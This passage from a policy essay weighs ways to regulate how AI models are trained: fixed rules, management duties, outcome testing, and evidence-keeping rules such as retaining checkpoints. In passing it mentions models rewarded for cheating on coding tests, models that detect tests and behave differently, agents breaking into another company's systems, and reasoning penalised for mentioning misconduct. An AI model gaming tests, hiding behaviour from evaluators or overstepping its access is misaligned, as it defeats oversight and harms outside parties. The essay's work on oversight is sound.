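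Rules about which data or rewards to use face a more serious objection, because the science is immature. The experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that a ban on training data about badly behaved AI might do little good. In an older example from Coglianese and Crum, a ban on using race as a variable may not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate through postcodes. The ban may even stop developers from finding the problem.

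Supporters of prescriptive rules can reply that waiting for settled science also has drawbacks, and that lawmakers can revise a rule. The AI Act provides some ways to learn from experience. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the resulting reports must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. But member states have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, which are meant for AI systems rather than for training frontier models. A developer might change its training method several times before a lesson from a sandbox became law.

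### Should developers choose their own methods?

Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators should put AI on a "leash" instead of building "guardrails" around it. A guardrail is a fixed rule, which requires a regulator to know in advance where the dangers are. A leash gives developers flexibility but works only with continuing oversight. They think AI varies too much and changes too quickly for fixed rules or uniform tests to be the main form of protection, and that developers know more than regulators about how their models work.

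Their proposal does reach into training. A regulator designing management duties would ask whether a company's aims match the public interest and whether the company conveys them to the model carefully, for instance through a well-defined loss function. For a social media algorithm, the regulator might ask whether it simply maximises the time people spend watching. Companies would have to document such goals and possible failures, and might have to show regulators their training data and other records. A developer whose coding tests rewarded cheating would have to explain why it trusted those tests, even though the law did not specify any tests.

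A duty like this can also continue to apply when the technology changes. If developers replaced reinforcement learning with another method, they would still have to identify the new method's risks and justify their choices. Under the Code's recitals, a company that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art. A fixed list of training practices could discourage companies from looking for such means.

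The main objection to management duties is that a company may write the required plans without changing how it works. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that organisations sometimes "go through the motions", and conclude that regulators or other outsiders must audit them. The PIP case shows that an audit can also be a formality.

Management duties could be made stricter for companies or methods with a bad record. Coglianese and Crum suggest more frequent monitoring, greater disclosure of test results or even a requirement that the regulator approve the company's management plan. A developer whose agents had broken into another company's systems could then need approval for its training plan before starting another large run. The Code has a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, but it doesn't explicitly set stricter duties for companies with a bad record.

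Critics can also point out that good management doesn't help when nobody has the necessary knowledge. A head of research may take full responsibility for a model's goals and still not know how to train a model to be reliably honest. But this is an even stronger objection to prescribing training methods, because a legislature would have to choose a method with less information than the developer has. Management duties at least require the people with the most information to look for problems and record what they find.

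### Should the law judge only the finished model?

Harm to people comes from what a model does, however it was trained. A law that regulated only the model's behaviour would leave developers free to find better training methods. It would also apply equally to a model with carefully documented training and to an openly available one whose history nobody knows. The PIP case gives this approach some support, since one laboratory test of an implant could have revealed the problem that years of audits missed.

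Judging the result works well when a product has a narrow purpose. Coglianese and Crum accept, for instance, that regulators could require a car's AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes. They doubt that such tests can work as well for general-purpose models, because those models have too many uses.

The FDA had a similar concern about software in 1996. It concluded that verification, or even validation, could not ensure a proper design for some devices, especially those with extensive software, so it applied design controls to all automated devices. Language models are also difficult to test because they may detect a test and behave differently.

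A record of which behaviour was rewarded in training does not depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested. This is an advantage over testing, although defenders of testing can answer with some force that training records are also hard to interpret, and that evaluators with access to a model's activations may learn more from the model than from its history.

Another weakness is timing, because a model used only inside a company can cause harm before anyone assesses a finished product, as OpenAI's internal research model did in July 2026. Making companies pay for harm would give them a reason to be careful, but it may not compensate the victims. PIP was insolvent by the time Schmitt's case reached the courts, and a large AI accident could cost more than even a rich company could pay.

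Under this approach, a developer would not have to reveal its rewards or training environments. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish such details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that has a legal duty of confidentiality, as the AI Office does. It is a particular problem for prescriptive rules, because if the Office learned in confidence that one developer's method worked best, it could not require everyone to use that method without revealing it to the developer's competitors.

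### Proposals outside the EU

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered "ongoing or planned activities related to training" large models. Coglianese and Crum count it as another example of management-based regulation. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

California regulates the development of frontier models but does not specify the data, rewards or checkpoints companies use to train them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from development. It also protects employees who report such risk. The law is similar enough to the EU's approach that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both SB 53 and the Code. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter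 bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism in place before they began training a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and allow the government to block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

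The proposal combines management duties with two firm limits. The power to block training would be clearer than anything in the AI Act. The waiting period would directly limit one training decision by stopping a new model from immediately writing tasks or grading answers for its successor. Neither limit requires the government to know which reward produces good goals, but officials would still need evidence from inside the company to decide which training is risky. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, so lawmakers should check whether smaller competitors could afford to comply.

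In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would help even against models trained outside the reach of a particular law. It would help less with harm inside a laboratory, where a model might influence its successor before the rest of society encountered either.

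They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This would make a general rule about graders difficult to write, because an inspector can check whether a grader recognises a correct proof much more easily than whether it recognises good advice.

### Rules that protect the evidence

Management duties can coexist with a few fixed rules, as Coglianese and Crum accept. Given the current science, the most defensible fixed rules would require developers to preserve evidence about a model without dictating its goals. For example, a law could require developers to keep checkpoints from before and after a serious training problem, record which behaviour was rewarded, and investigate severe alerts within a set time. It could also forbid them to penalise a model's reasoning for mentioning misconduct.

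A regulator would not need to know how to train an honest model before making such rules. The rules would also support the other approaches. An executive responsible for monitoring research could not easily overlook an alert that the law required somebody to investigate, and evaluators of the finished model could compare it with earlier checkpoints.

These rules could still become outdated. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, a ban on penalising their reasoning would achieve little, though it would probably do little harm. Keeping checkpoints carries a more immediate risk, because a thief could steal any stored copy of a powerful model. A sensible rule would limit how long developers had to keep checkpoints and require the same security for them as for the current model.
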